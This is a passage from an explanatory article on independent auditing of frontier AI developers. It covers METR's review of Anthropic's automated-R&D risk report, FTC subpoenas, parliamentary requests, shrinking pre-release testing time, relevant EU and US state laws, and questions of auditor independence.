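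In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the auditors too. If auditors publish only a verdict, a company could hire friendly auditors and few people would notice. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, and would like outside investigators to produce new evidence instead of only checking those claims.

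METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an auditor can add when it sees the private version. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

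The public wording was literally true of 1.97, but a reader could easily have imagined something like 1.4. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted by Chan and Huamani).

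### Who can demand the evidence?

METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it, whereas a government can compel a company to hand over evidence. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

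If Anthropic turns down a request from METR, METR can complain in public or stop working with the company, whereas the FTC can ask a court to enforce a subpoena. But the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which fits a misleading claim about safety better than a dangerous model whose risks the company described honestly.

The FTC would also need people who can interpret the evidence, because benchmark scores and training records are of little use to an investigator who doesn't know which comparisons are fair. METR has that expertise but can't compel anyone to hand over evidence. Because the FTC generally keeps material from its investigations confidential, a subpoena may leave the public with less information than METR's redacted report did.

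Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. The company declined, citing the same concern about helping other developers. In a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied that this was a reason not to publish the material but did not rule out sharing it confidentially with a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

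That seems a fair answer to the company's stated reason, provided the committee can keep the document secret. A confidential copy would let someone other than Anthropic and METR see whether the redactions were justified. The committee would still need expert advisers to understand it.

### Is there time to audit a model before its release?

OpenAI spent about six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025 testers sometimes had only days, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process.

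Automation can do in an hour what once took a week, so a shorter audit is not necessarily a worse one. It helps less when testers have to notice something they weren't looking for and then design a new test to find out what it means.

Companies now release models much more often. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. These release dates don't show how long Google tested each model. Several could have been in testing at once since the summer, and auditors may be able to reuse much of their work if the models are closely related.

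But the pace of releases does affect how many auditors are needed. If a company releases four models every seven weeks and each audit takes four weeks, an average of 2.3 audits will be under way at any time. If each audit took eleven weeks, as METR's work at Anthropic did, the average would be 6.3. At two and a half people per audit, that would occupy about sixteen full-time auditors for one company. This only illustrates the scale, because METR was studying the company's rate of progress, not clearing a particular model.

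An audit before release may also come too late, because the company's staff may already have been using the model for weeks. METR's assessment used the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. Brinsa notes that a model in internal use can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only about its predecessor. The company may have tested the model first, but that is not the same as an outside audit.

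METR published its judgement of the 15 July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Anthropic may have heard the conclusion earlier, since it had to check the text for confidential material, but nobody outside the two organisations could act on it until it was published.

Auditors who work inside a company could shorten that delay. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace. They could hear about a new model before most employees start using it, but that would not necessarily let them delay its use.

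### Which laws require an outside audit?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but lets developers do the testing themselves. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they have looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Once the Act's postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI apply, providers will also be able to assess their own compliance for most of those uses, such as hiring.

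If the European Commission appoints experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, it can act on their findings, which gives those findings legal force.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by disclosing that none did. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required an annual outside audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

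Under the California law, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so a company could face a penalty if auditors find that it broke its own published framework.

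New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law and creates a state office to oversee large developers. Like California's law, the act as enacted does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. Companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but a pledge is easier to abandon than a legal duty.

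A company listed on an American stock exchange must have an independent accountant audit its annual accounts. Investors in such an AI company can therefore rely on a required outside check of its revenue, but not of its claims about safety.

### How independent is an invited auditor?

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free tokens (the units in which they meter use of their models). Bot Mutiny says that in the Anthropic assessment, METR used the tokens mostly for data analysis.

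In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

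METR's findings are some evidence against the first charge. METR publicly called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and the company's August report an understatement, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. However, in both cases it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from existing models was low. It may have agreed because the risk really was low, but outsiders would need to see more of the evidence to judge.

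The lack of authority is harder to remedy. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody threatens to withdraw access. A law that guaranteed qualified auditors access would remove much of that pressure. So would a rule that someone other than the company chooses the auditor.

Even with guaranteed access, auditors need somebody to act on what they find. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10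 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR's report may have influenced that change, but the public record does not show whether it did. Anthropic decided for itself whether it had met the threshold, and METR could not have forced it to slow down if Anthropic had decided otherwise. OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers in October shows that passing information to an evaluator can also cause disputes inside a company.

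The auditors' report on the hospital's fifty-minute queue may go only to the manager who set the staffing level, and that manager could file it and keep the same number of pharmacists. If the contract also requires the auditors to send a copy to the hospital's board, which can pay for more pharmacists, the board will at least know that the hospital needs them.
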